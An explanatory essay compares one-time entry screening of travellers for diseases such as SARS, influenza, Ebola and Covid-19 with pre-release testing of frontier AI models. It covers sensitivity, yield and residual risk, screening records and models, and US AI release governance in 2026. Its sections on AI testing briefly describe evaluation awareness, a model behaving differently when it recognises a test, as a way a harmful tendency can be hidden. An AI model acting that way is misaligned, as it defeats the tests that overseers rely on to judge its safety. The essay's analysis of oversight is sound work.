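# What one-time entry screening of travellers teaches about releasing AI models on the strength of pre-release tests

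## How do border health checks and pre-release AI tests work?

Entry screening is a health check that a country gives arriving travellers to find those carrying a particular infectious disease. Officials take temperatures, look for visible symptoms, ask questions or run a laboratory test. Countries screened arrivals for SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2003, pandemic influenza in 2009, Ebola from 2014 and Covid-19 from 2020. Pre-release evaluation is a similar step for artificial intelligence, in which a developer or a government tests a new model's abilities or behaviour before the developer releases it to users. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because they are the most likely to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

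Border health checks and pre-release AI tests can both serve as gates, meaning that a traveller or model goes through only after passing. Both usually happen once, when the traveller enters the country or the model reaches the public. Border checks are much older, and health authorities have had time to learn about the infected people the checks missed. AI developers have only a few years of comparable experience, with far fewer models than any airport has passengers, so they might learn something about their own tests from the border records.

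### A traveller's check

*Exit and Entry Screening Practices for Infectious Diseases among Travelers* (Mouchtouri, Christoforidou and colleagues, 2019) reviews fifteen years of published experience with health checks at airports, ports and land crossings. The usual procedure, which the paper takes from World Health Organization guidance, has two stages.

Arriving passengers first go through primary screening, carried out by staff who may have no medical training. The staff look for signs of illness, take each passenger's temperature, and hand out a questionnaire about symptoms and possible exposure to the disease. A thermometer registers a fever whatever the passenger writes on the form. Only the exposure question can flag someone at this stage who feels and looks well, and it works only if the passenger knows about the exposure and reports it honestly.

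Most passengers then collect their luggage and leave. Anyone who has a fever, looks ill or reports an exposure goes on to secondary screening, where someone with medical or public health training interviews them at greater length, takes their temperature again and does a focused medical and laboratory examination. Depending on the findings, the passenger may go free, receive treatment, or go into isolation if they are ill or quarantine if they have been exposed and may still fall ill.

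Airports screen in stages because none could give every arrival a medical examination. The doctor therefore sees only the people whom the first stage flags. A better laboratory test would not catch an infected passenger who has no fever and answers "no" to every question, because that passenger never reaches the laboratory.

Some countries screen every arriving traveller, while others screen only those on certain routes or with a recent stay in an affected area. Some screen routinely and others only during an outbreak. Countries also screen for reasons besides finding cases. Mouchtouri and colleagues list side benefits reported in published studies, such as discouraging ill people from travelling, informing passengers about the disease and keeping flights to affected areas running, but say the size of these effects is hard to assess. They are also wary of applying results from one disease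 to another, because so much depends on how long symptoms take to appear and how many infected people never have any.

### A model's check

AI developers have no common protocol like the one the World Health Organization gives border officials, but their checks tend to follow the same steps.

Testers begin with ability tests, which measure what the model can do at its best. They give it tasks whose outcomes can be checked, such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to take over a machine on a sealed network, and count how many it completes. For a fair test, they have to supply good tools, allow repeated attempts and sometimes use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, a low score may be due more to the test than to the model's limits.

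Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Testers might invent an office, give the model email access and a task, and make it possible to finish sooner by breaking a rule. They run the scenario many times and review what the model did. The results can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because this may change how it behaves. One way to reduce this problem is a deployment simulation, in which the new model answers real conversations from an earlier model's use. Since these conversations come from real use, they look like ordinary work.

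In expert attack testing, which developers usually call red-teaming, specialists in computer security, biology or other fields spend days or weeks trying to make the model do things that its safeguards should prevent. They work from outside the model and test the whole product, including any filters the developer has placed around the model. The developer can repair the weaknesses they find before release, but nobody knows which weaknesses they missed.

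The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set in writing beforehand and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most serious risks, has two capability thresholds, for example, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

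A model that crosses the High threshold can still be released, just as a passenger with a temperature can still be allowed in, but the developer must do more first. The word "sufficiently" leaves the final decision to the judgement of executives who also have a product to sell. They can add safeguards, hold the model back for more testing, or choose a staged release, which gives the model to a few users first and widens access as evidence comes in. The company's own staff and systems may already be using the model before release. Safeguards are required during development at the Critical level because a model that is capable enough could do harm at that stage too.

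### How to measure a check

A few standard measures describe how well any such check works. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose that two airports each check 1,000 arriving travellers, and that the second stage confirms every infected person the first stage picks out.

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected travellers | 10 | 90 |
| Infected and found | 9 | 9 |
| Infected and missed | 1 | 81 |
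| Healthy but stopped | 99 | 91 |
| Healthy and let through | 891 | 819 |
| **Prevalence** | 1% | 9% |
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 10% |
| **Specificity** | 90% | 90% |
| **Yield** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| **Infected share of those let through** | 0.1% | 9% |

Prevalence is the share of people checked who are true cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the check detects, and specificity is the share of harmless people that it lets through. Yield is the number of true cases found divided by the number of people checked. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the check has let someone through. The "missed" row of the table shows this risk as a number of travellers, and the percentage at the bottom shows it for any one person who has passed.

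The two airports report the same yield, nine cases per thousand travellers. Airport A has a good check and few infected arrivals. Airport B has a great many infected arrivals and hardly notices them. The yields agree because yield is prevalence multiplied by sensitivity:

0.01 × 0.90 = 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009

A health minister who knew only that figure could not tell whether one infected person had walked out of the airport or eighty-one. The same uncertainty applies to the very low yields that US airports recorded for Covid-19 in 2020.

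Airport B is in fact worse than it looks. Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity. The infected share of those let through is then

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

At Airport B, 9% of the travellers who pass the check are infected (0.081 / 0.900), the same share as before screening. The check stops one in ten infected travellers and one in ten healthy ones, so it works no better than stopping every tenth passenger. Whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, passing a check gives no information about whether a traveller is infected.

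To tell the two airports apart, someone has to count the cases that screening missed. That count has to come from people who fall ill after entering the country and go to a clinic, because the screening itself can't provide it. Mouchtouri and colleagues therefore searched national surveillance records for cases that countries had reported while screening was under way, and compared them with the cases that screening had found.

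Sensitivity here means the share of all infected people that a check detects. That total includes undetectable cases, meaning people who show no sign the check could pick up at the time, however well staff do it. If seven in ten infected passengers have no fever, a thermometer that reads every fever correctly still has a sensitivity of only 30%.

All of these measures can in principle be applied to AI models. A "true case" becomes a model with a dangerous property, and a false alarm becomes a harmless model that the developer delays or restricts unnecessarily. However, the counts are tiny. A developer that has tested ten models and found none of them dangerous has a yield of zero and faces much the same uncertainty as the minister, because the models may be safe or the tests may be weak. Residual risk for a model must also include how much harm a missed danger could do, since one model may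 serve many millions of people.

### Who decides on release in late 2026

In the United States, the developer still largely decides whether to release a model. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. It covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal deployment, where the concern is that a model could get round human oversight. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The rules are changing quickly. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, published by eWeek, reported that the company reworked its controls in August, which added about 20% to the computing used during development.

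The federal government's role is newer and less settled. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The benchmarking process is to measure the advanced hacking abilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The framework would let a developer ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to one that does, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

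This looks rather like the two stages at the airport. The benchmark sorts models, and those above the threshold go on to a closer examination. But under the definition above, the order creates a check and not a gate, because it has no rule for what happens if a model does badly in that examination. It also expressly rules out being read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

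The order sets a window of up to 30 days before a model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The general public would presumably get access later. News reports often describe the window incorrectly as up to 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could meet the order's terms by handing over a model for two days. The Congressional Research Service told members of Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that gaps could open if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

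A White House official said at the start of August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is not, but the White House has not published it, so what the public knows comes mainly from people who attended briefings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources:

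- A covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework contains no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are outside it.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
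- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the version they intend to release.

That last request is sensible, since a test result applies to the version the testers examined. Open models may not stay excluded. At the same briefing, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting and did not disclose how it will evaluate models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

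How voluntary this is remains in dispute. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to suspend access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model broadly on 9 July, after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. The events are well documented, and a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic would hesitate to refuse a request. Still, the government took both steps before the framework existed, and it acted against Anthropic under export-control powers that do not come from the order. Anthropic's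 models were also already in use, so only the GPT-5.6 case resembles a requirement for approval before release, and there the government made a request.

Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements for pre-release testing with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

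Outsiders have tried to learn more about the August framework, with little success. The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres with the necessary security clearances assess the process. Without the benchmark, the threshold or the results, outsiders cannot estimate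 the sensitivity or specificity of the government's test.

### The two procedures side by side

Each part of the border procedure has a rough counterpart in the release of a model.

| At the border | For an AI model |
|---|---|
| Traveller | Model, in the version under test |
| Infection | Dangerous property: a harmful ability or tendency |
| Incubation, when an infected person has no symptoms yet | Danger that appears later, for instance when users connect the model to new tools |
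| Hidden symptoms, through a fever-reducing drug or a false answer | Altered behaviour under test |
| Primary screening | First ability and behaviour tests, compared with a threshold |
| Secondary screening | Closer study and expert attack testing |
| Isolation or quarantine | Delay, added safeguards or staged release |
| Arrival in the country | Release |
| Disease surveillance inside the country | Post-release monitoring: continuing observation of the model's behaviour, use and harms |

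Entry screening can miss infected travellers because they are still incubating the disease or because their symptoms are hidden, and these problems call for different remedies. During incubation, a thermometer may have nothing to detect, so a second check some days later would do more good than a better instrument today. If a passenger has taken paracetamol to bring down a fever, a test that does not depend on temperature or honesty might detect the infection at once. With AI models, the first problem arises when a danger depends on circumstances that do not exist until after release. The second arises when a model already has a harmful tendency but behaves better because it recognises the test.

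## How many infected travellers has entry screening found?

In most outbreaks entry screening has found very few infected travellers, and in several it has found none. The table shows some of the larger programmes. Most of the figures come from a review by Mouchtouri and colleagues, which covers programmes up to 2018. *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of the US programme for Covid-19.

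| Disease and place | Travellers screened | Picked out for a closer look | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Australia, 2003 | 1.84 million | 794 | 0 |
| SARS, Canada, 2003 | 677,494 | 2,478 | 0 |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | 442,973 | 136 | 0 |
| Influenza, Auckland, 2009 | 456,518 | 406 | 4 |
| Influenza, New South Wales, 2009 | 625,147 | 5,845 | 3 |
| Influenza, Japan, April–June 2009 | 471,733 | 805 | 15 |
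| Influenza, Taiwan, 2009 | 1,732,455 | 2,685 | 12 |
| Ebola, US, October 2014–January 2015 | 7,587 | 543 | 0 |
| Ebola, UK, 2014–2015 | about 5,000 | 9 | 0 |
| Covid-19, US, 2020 | 766,044 | 298 | 9 |
| Dengue fever, Taiwan, 2007–2010 | 52,047,769 | 48,115 | 406 |

Countries differed in whom they counted as needing a closer look, so the third column is only a rough guide.

### SARS, influenza and Ebola

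From 14 May 2003, every air passenger arriving in Canada had to answer three written questions about fever, coughing or trouble breathing, and contact with a SARS patient. A nurse saw anyone who answered yes to any of them. *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,478 passengers answered yes and all were cleared. Thermal cameras at Toronto and Vancouver picked out 95 arrivals, who were also cleared. Canada's airport measures cost about 7.55 million Canadian dollars.

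But only five people with SARS entered Canada between March and May, and none had symptoms at the airport. From this, St. John and colleagues estimated that there were about 1.1 infected travellers per million arrivals. At that rate, even a perfect test would, on average, have found fewer than one case among the 677,494 people who filled in the form.

Low prevalence explains the Australian result less well. *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans* (Selvey, Antão and Hall, 2015) cites a count of 29 people with suspected or probable SARS who already had symptoms when they landed. Border staff identified four of them. None of the four proved to be a confirmed case, but staff were looking for symptoms, whatever the cause, and they missed the other 25.

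The 2009 influenza pandemic gives a better measure of sensitivity, because many more infected people were travelling and several countries counted those whom screening missed. In Singapore, airport screening found 15 of the first 116 infected people who had recently travelled abroad, or 13%. Selvey and colleagues report lower shares elsewhere, between 5.8% and 6.7%, with 10 of 151 found in Japan, 3 of 45 in New South Wales and 4 of 69 in Auckland. Japanese screeners missed 141 people, 24 of whom already had symptoms on arrival.

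Some places caught a larger share. Taiwan caught 12 of 59 imported cases. *Entry screening to delay local transmission of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (Cowling, Lau and colleagues, 2010) cites a personal communication that Hong Kong caught about a third. The highest share, 37% in mainland China, comes from a review by Ryu, Gao and colleagues (2020), *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*.

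All these percentages depend on someone's estimate of how many infected people arrived. Hale, Hoskins and Baker (2012), in *Screening for Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09, Auckland International Airport, New Zealand*, show how rough that can be. New Zealand had confirmed 312 cases during the screening period. About 32% of early patients had caught the virus abroad, and 69% of international arrivals came through Auckland:

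312 × 0.32 × 0.69 ≈ 69

Screening found four of an estimated 69 cases, a sensitivity of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 14%). The 32% came from the first 100 patients, and the share probably fell as the virus spread locally, which would make 69 too high. But many people with mild influenza never see a doctor, which would make it too low. Hale and colleagues think the second error is probably larger, so the true sensitivity may have been below 5.8%. Auckland relied mostly on ill passengers coming forward and used no thermal cameras. Japan and New South Wales used them and got similar results, although the counts are too small for a close comparison.

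Ebola should be easier to screen for, since people become contagious only once they have symptoms, and the symptoms are severe. But none of the five countries in Mouchtouri and colleagues' review that screened arrivals during the West African epidemic found a case. The ill travellers they found had other diseases. Japan, for example, identified nine people, four of whom had malaria and four influenza. US officials assessed about 38,000 arrivals between October 2014 and February 2016, and Cohen, Brown and colleagues report in *Travel and Border Health Measures to Prevent the International Spread of Ebola* that only one turned out to have Ebola. He was an aid worker who had no symptoms at the airport and later reported his illness to the local health department. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone also screened about 300,000 departing travellers and found no cases, while four infected passengers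 flew abroad without obvious symptoms.

Entry screening returned in 2026 because of a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United States began screening some travellers at major airports in May (McCarthy, *U.S. Begins Screening Some Travelers for Ebola at Major International Airports*) and had extended the screening to Atlanta by early June (Medical Daily, *Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson Airport Becomes an Ebola Screening Hub as World Cup Opens*, 2026). By late October, African health authorities had confirmed about 4,700 deaths. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had identified no related case in the United States (WAAV-AM, *U.S. Announces New Ebola Screening Requirement for International Air Travelers*, 2026), so airport screening had found none. This doesn't show how well the screening worked, because the United States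 was also keeping people who had recently been in Congo off commercial flights. Since 3 November, every air passenger bound for the United States has had to sign a declaration that they have not been in Congo in the previous 21 days.

Screening has worked best against dengue fever in Taiwan, which has checked all arrivals for it since 2003. Between 2007 and 2010 it found 406 of the 910 known imported cases, or 45%. But it found only one case per 128,000 travellers, a lower rate than the US Covid-19 programme's one per 85,000. Mouchtouri and colleagues attribute the programme's success in Taiwan partly to symptoms that staff can see or measure, and partly to years of routine practice. The 45% is a share of known cases, so it leaves out infected people who never felt ill enough to see a doctor.

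### The US programme of 2020

US screening for Covid-19 began on 17 January 2020 at three airports, with passengers from Wuhan, China. By the end of May it covered travellers at 15 airports who had recently been in mainland China, Iran, Brazil or most of western Europe. Border officers identified these travellers, who then went through the usual two stages. The questions covered symptoms in the past day and contact with a Covid-19 patient in the past two weeks. A medical officer at the airport carried out the second stage and could send people to a local hospital or clinic.

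Dollard and colleagues give the numbers at each step:

- 766,044 travellers went through screening.
- 298 met the criteria for assessment by the medical officer. Of these, 278 had symptoms, 16 had been in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and 4 reported contact with a patient.
- 40 of those with symptoms went on to a hospital or clinic.
- 35 had a laboratory test.
- 9 tested positive.

Only five of the nine had a fever that the airport thermometer registered.

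Another 14 infected travellers, more than the screening found, were identified in other ways. Airlines and airport partners reported six through the established procedure for ill passengers, and the CDC was notified that the other eight had tested positive before travelling.

The CDC transferred about $57 million to the Department of Homeland Security to support the operation. That comes to more than $6 million for each case found, not counting the CDC's own spending on staff, equipment and quarantine housing. On the busiest day, 20 March, the airports had about 750 screeners on duty.

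Laboratory tests were scarce in early 2020, which made some difference to how few cases the programme found but cannot explain most of the result. Even if all 263 travellers who reached the medical officer and had no laboratory test were infected, testing them would have raised the total to only 272 cases, or about one per 2,800 travellers. The other 765,746 people had already left, so more tests at the hospital would not have reached them. AI developers who test in stages could have the same problem, because better expert attack testing will do little good if the first ability tests seldom lead to it.

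The CDC stopped the programme on 14 September 2020. Dollard and colleagues, who worked on it, concluded that checking for symptoms is an ineffective way to find Covid-19. Infected people can pass on the virus without feeling ill, which health officials did not know when screening began. Those who do feel ill have symptoms that many other infections also cause. The programme was using a lot of money and staff to find nine cases. The CDC switched to advising travellers, improving the response to visibly ill passengers, and encouraging laboratory tests before and after flights.

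Results elsewhere varied. *Effectiveness of Point of Entry Health Screening Measures among Travelers* (Kakulu, Kimaro and Mpolya, 2024) describes a Taiwanese study in which temperature and symptom checks found 32.7% of 320 imported Covid-19 cases. In Mumbai, thermal scanners flagged three of 165,882 passengers. None of the three was infected, while the ordinary disease surveillance programme found 49 cases.

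Kakulu and colleagues take a more favourable view of screening than the CDC did, especially where countries combined it with laboratory tests. They report that detection rates in observational studies ranged from 2% to 77.9%. The 2% is the share of 320 people picked out at an Indian airport who proved to be infected. The 77.9% comes from an Italian port, where a second test confirmed 212 of 272 positive rapid tests. Both figures cover only the people whom the checks stopped, so neither measures sensitivity, the share of all infected travellers that screening caught.

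### What became of the travellers who passed?

Dollard and colleagues could not say how many infected people the US programme had let through, because no national system matched later Covid-19 cases to the list of arrivals. Two states tried to do this matching themselves.

Shaum (2023) compared the records of 8,272 screened travellers bound for Colorado with the state's register of Covid-19 cases. A computer search by name, date of birth, address and other details found 949 possible matches. Two investigators checked each match by hand and accepted 80. In 14 of these, the traveller became a confirmed case within 14 days of arriving, which is 0.17% of those screened. Four of the 14 said their symptoms had begun on the day they landed, but the airport check had missed them. Those with a later recorded date typically had their first symptoms three days after arrival.

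Myers, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and Monitoring of International Travelers During the Initial Phase*, compared 11,574 travellers who had arrived in California from China and Iran earlier in the year with the 26,182 cases the state had recorded by mid-April, and found three matches. One of the three tested positive about six weeks after coming home, so may well have caught the virus in California.

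As an illustration only, the Colorado rate can be applied to everyone the programme screened:

14 / 8,272 × 766,044 ≈ 1,300

The nine cases found at the airports would be less than 1% of the estimated 1,300, but that estimate could be much too high or much too low. It may be too high because some of the Colorado travellers probably caught the virus after landing, and others may have recovered from an earlier infection but still carried traces of it. It may be too low because tests were hard to get that spring, people with mild infections often weren't tested, and misspelt names or missing addresses would have hidden some matches.

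The estimate depends even more on when travellers arrived. Thirteen of Colorado's 14 cases arrived in March, when the rate was 0.37%, compared with 0.02% across all the other months. March arrivals made up 43% of the Colorado group, and the national estimate would be higher or lower if their share of all arrivals nationally were larger or smaller. The California rate gives a national total of only about 200 cases, and nine cases would be less than 5% of even that total.

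Both states could make these counts only because they had a list of who had passed the check and a separate register of who later fell ill. A similar count for AI would need records that link each serious incident to a particular model and to that model's pre-release test results.

### The other benefits of screening

One claimed side benefit of screening is that sick people who expect a check may decide not to fly. Dollard and colleagues suggest that this might have happened in 2020, and Cohen and colleagues suggest the same for Ebola, though they call the effect "difficult to assess". People who stayed at home would not appear in the yield, and nobody has counted them. There is some evidence that screening did not deter everyone. According to a study in Mouchtouri and colleagues' review, some travellers hid their symptoms during the SARS outbreak to reach Taiwan, where treatment cost less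 than in Hong Kong. During the Ebola epidemic, some presented passports that did not show where they had been.

There is better evidence that exit screening kept flights going. In 2014 many airlines stopped flying to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the few that continued insisted on health checks before departure. Those flights carried medical supplies and aid workers, so the checks were useful even though they found no cases, but this benefit cannot be attributed to entry screening.

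Screening also gives officials a chance to inform people. Every traveller in the US programme received a card advising them to stay at home for 14 days, but Dollard and colleagues do not report how many did. Selvey and colleagues cite one evaluation of similar notices, which US officials gave to travellers from Haiti during a cholera epidemic in 2010. It found a small positive effect on whether people sought medical care. Selvey and colleagues recommend giving travellers information and dropping the screening, since a country can hand out leaflets without screening anyone.

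Collecting contact details is the easiest benefit to measure. In 2003 Canada waited weeks for airlines to supply passenger lists, until a form that passengers filled in before landing cut the wait to two days. In the US programme, 98.1% of the records staff collected by hand had both a phone number and an address. After the programme ended, only 22% of the records from airlines and federal databases had both.

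Health departments could not always use the details collected from travellers. The CDC passed on the records of about 68% of those screened, and six states declined to receive any because they had more urgent work. California's health department spent 1,694 staff hours in seven weeks correcting records and sending them to local officials. It had been following a median of 1,431 new travellers a week, compared with 21 a week for Ebola in 2014–2015. Myers and colleagues judge the Ebola monitoring effective.

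Screening might also delay an epidemic. Cowling and colleagues compared 26 countries during the 2009 influenza pandemic, measuring the time from each country's first imported case to its first local case with no known link to travel. This took 14 days on average in the five countries without screening and between 21 and 26 days, depending on the method, in countries with screening. The often-quoted delay of 7 to 12 days comes from this difference. An extra week or two could help hospitals prepare.

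The evidence for that delay is thin. The confidence interval for every method includes no delay. The medians hardly support one either, at 22 days both in countries without screening and in countries that used health forms, staff watching for symptoms or thermal scanners. The average for the unscreened group is low because some of those five countries reported their first imported and first local cases at about the same time. Countries that screened may also have had better measures against the virus at home, or may have noticed their first imported case sooner, which would lengthen the interval without slowing the epidemic. With better surveillance, they could also have spotted local spread earlier, which would make the delay look too short. *Transmission Dynamics, Border Entry Screening, and School Holidays* (Yu, Cauchemez and colleagues, 2012) put the delay from screening in China at less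 than four days.

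## Why does a single check miss infected travellers?

Most infected travellers who pass a health check have no symptoms yet and do not know they have been exposed, so staff can do their work perfectly and still miss them. Others have a fever that the scanner misses, or hide an exposure they know about, and a better check might have caught them. The two groups are hard to count at an airport, so epidemiologists estimate their sizes with models.

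Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith built a model for six diseases, including influenza, SARS and Ebola, in *Effectiveness of traveller screening for emerging pathogens is shaped by epidemiology* (2015). Gostic, Gomez and colleagues adapted the model to Covid-19 in *Estimated effectiveness of symptom and risk screening* (2020), about eight weeks after China reported the first cases.

### The model, step by step

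The model covers only infected travellers, and takes each of them through the same steps. These are the main figures for Covid-19:

1. The traveller arrives at the departure airport some number of days after catching the virus.
2. Symptoms begin only after an incubation period, which differs from person to person and averages about 5.5 days. A traveller who caught the virus more recently than that will usually have no symptoms.
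3. Some people never develop a fever or a cough. Nobody knew how many in early 2020, so the model uses 5%, 25% and 50% as the best, middle and worst cases.
4. About 20% of infected travellers know that they may have caught the virus.
5. The traveller passes a thermal scanner, which detects 70% of fevers.
6. The traveller fills in a questionnaire. Of those who know about an exposure, 25% admit it.
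7. The flight and the time around it take 24 hours, during which some travellers fall ill. The scan and the questionnaire then take place again on arrival.

Failing any one of these tests is enough to stop a traveller. The outcome depends mostly on whether the traveller has symptoms and whether they know about an exposure. The chances below follow from the 70% and 25% figures, for a traveller whose condition stays the same during the flight.

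| Infected traveller | Found by one check | Found by departure and arrival checks |
|---|---|---|
| Has symptoms and knows about an exposure | 78% | 95% |
| Has symptoms only | 70% | 91% |
| Knows about an exposure only | 25% | 44% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row shows travellers whose infections are undetectable, so better scanners or more honest answers would not change their 0%. The misses in the other rows could in principle be corrected. The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high because they treat the two checks as independent. Someone who lies on a form at departure will probably lie again on arrival, and Gostic and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that assuming independence was optimistic.

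Whether the scanner or the questionnaire finds more cases depends on the disease. Influenza has a short incubation period, so the scanner finds most of the cases that screening catches. Ebola takes about nine days to cause symptoms, but most patients can name the sick person they caught it from, so early in an epidemic the questionnaire finds half or more of the detected cases. In the 2015 model, the questionnaire is no help with MERS, a respiratory disease related to SARS, because nobody knew which exposures to ask about.

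### Results for Covid-19

Gostic and colleagues ran the Covid-19 model 1,000 times, each time with 30 infected travellers and a different set of plausible values for the uncertain inputs. In a growing epidemic, with only 5% of infections lacking symptoms and every traveller checked at both departure and arrival, screening detected a median of 30% of infected travellers (95% interval 10% to 53%). With a departure check alone and half of infections lacking symptoms, the median fell to about 10%.

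Even in the best case, nearly two thirds of infected travellers were undetectable. The checks found most of the rest, so missed fevers and dishonest answers explain only a small part of the failure.

A country that wants to keep a disease out has to catch every infected arrival. In every scenario, screening missed the first one in more than half of the simulations. The chance of catching at least the first two was between 2% and 11%, depending on the scenario, and the chance of catching at least the first three was never above 4%. Simple multiplication gives similar results. If each infected traveller has a 30% chance of being caught, the chance of catching two in a row is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the chance of catching three is under 3%.

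Screening works better once the epidemic stops growing in the place the traveller left. In the middle case, where 25% of infections cause no symptoms, an arrival check alone then finds about a third of infected travellers, and both checks together find nearly half.

Screening works worst while an epidemic is growing, which is when governments tend to introduce it. During growth, a larger share of infected travellers caught the virus too recently to have symptoms. Suppose everyone develops symptoms exactly five days after infection and goes into isolation after ten, so only people in their first ten days can fly. If the number of new infections is the same every day, half of the infected people who can fly caught the virus in the past five days and have no symptoms. Now suppose new infections double every five days. For every 100 people who caught the virus between five and ten days ago, 200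 have caught it since. Two thirds of infected travellers now have no symptoms, although the virus and the scanner are the same as before.

Good public health measures at the point of departure can also lower the detection rate. If people isolate as soon as they feel ill, fewer travellers with symptoms reach the airport, and a larger share of the infected people who fly are undetectable. The destination country is still better off because fewer infected people fly.

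### Why another model found more

Quilty, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, published a more favourable estimate the same month. They simulated 100 infected people planning a 12-hour journey, such as Beijing to London. Thermal scanning found 44 of them at exit and another 9 at entry, and missed 46. (The figures add up to 99 because of rounding.)

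Their assumptions explain most of the difference. They spread the travellers' departures evenly over the course of the infection, as in an epidemic that has stopped growing. They also assumed an average of 5.2 days of incubation, followed by 9.1 days of symptoms before the person was ill enough for hospital. About 64% of infected travellers would therefore be past incubation at departure:

9.1 / (5.2 + 9.1) ≈ 0.64

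Of these, 83% would have symptoms, since Quilty and colleagues assumed that 17% of infections never cause any, and the scanner would detect 86% of the fevers:

0.64 × 0.83 × 0.86 ≈ 0.45

That is close to the 44 in the simulation. By the same rough arithmetic, about 17 of the 46 missed travellers would never develop symptoms, about 27 would still be incubating the disease when they landed, and only one or two would have a fever that the scanners had missed. This model's estimate is more hopeful than the Gostic model's, but nearly all of its misses are undetectable cases too.

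It also shows why the number of travellers found at entry can be a poor measure of how well the entry check works. Quilty and colleagues estimated that entry screening would find 53 of the 100 travellers if there were no exit check, instead of 9. The exit check removes the easiest cases, which leaves entry screening to find travellers who fall ill during the flight or have a fever that the first scanner missed.

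Bays, Bennett and Finnie (2021), in *What effect might border screening have on preventing the importation of COVID-19*, modelled perfect checks at both exit and entry. The exit check stops everyone with symptoms, so the entry check can find only people whose symptoms begin during the flight. Even in the most favourable scenario, these people make up 8.8% of those who board with Covid-19, 34.8% with influenza, 9.7% with SARS and 3.0% with Ebola.

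| | Gostic and colleagues (2020), best case | Quilty and colleagues | Bays and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic at the point of departure | Growing | Not growing | Not growing |
| Infections that never cause symptoms | 5% | 17% | None |
| Time people can still fly with symptoms | 3–7 days | 9.1 days on average | None, because of the exit check |
| Fevers that the scanner detects | 60–90% | 86% | All |
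| Infected travellers found | 30% at exit and entry | 53% at exit and entry | At most 8.8% at entry |

The results in the bottom row differ mostly because the researchers disagreed about who would be on the plane, rather than about how well screening works.

### The ceiling on a single scan

Suppose that every infected traveller is already past the incubation period, which is the best possible situation for a thermal scanner. On Quilty and colleagues' figures, 83% have symptoms and the scanner detects 86% of fevers:

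0.83 × 0.86 ≈ 0.71

A single scan with an ordinary scanner can therefore find at most about 71% of infected travellers. A perfect scanner could find at most 83%, because the other 17% have no fever. With a realistic mixture of recent and older infections, a perfect scanner would find about 53% at exit (0.64 × 0.83), and an ordinary one would find 45%.

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from one person in a family cluster of six. Gostic and colleagues cite a later estimate, from a cruise ship quarantined off Japan, that about 35% of infections caused no symptoms. That would lower the ceiling from 71% to 56%.

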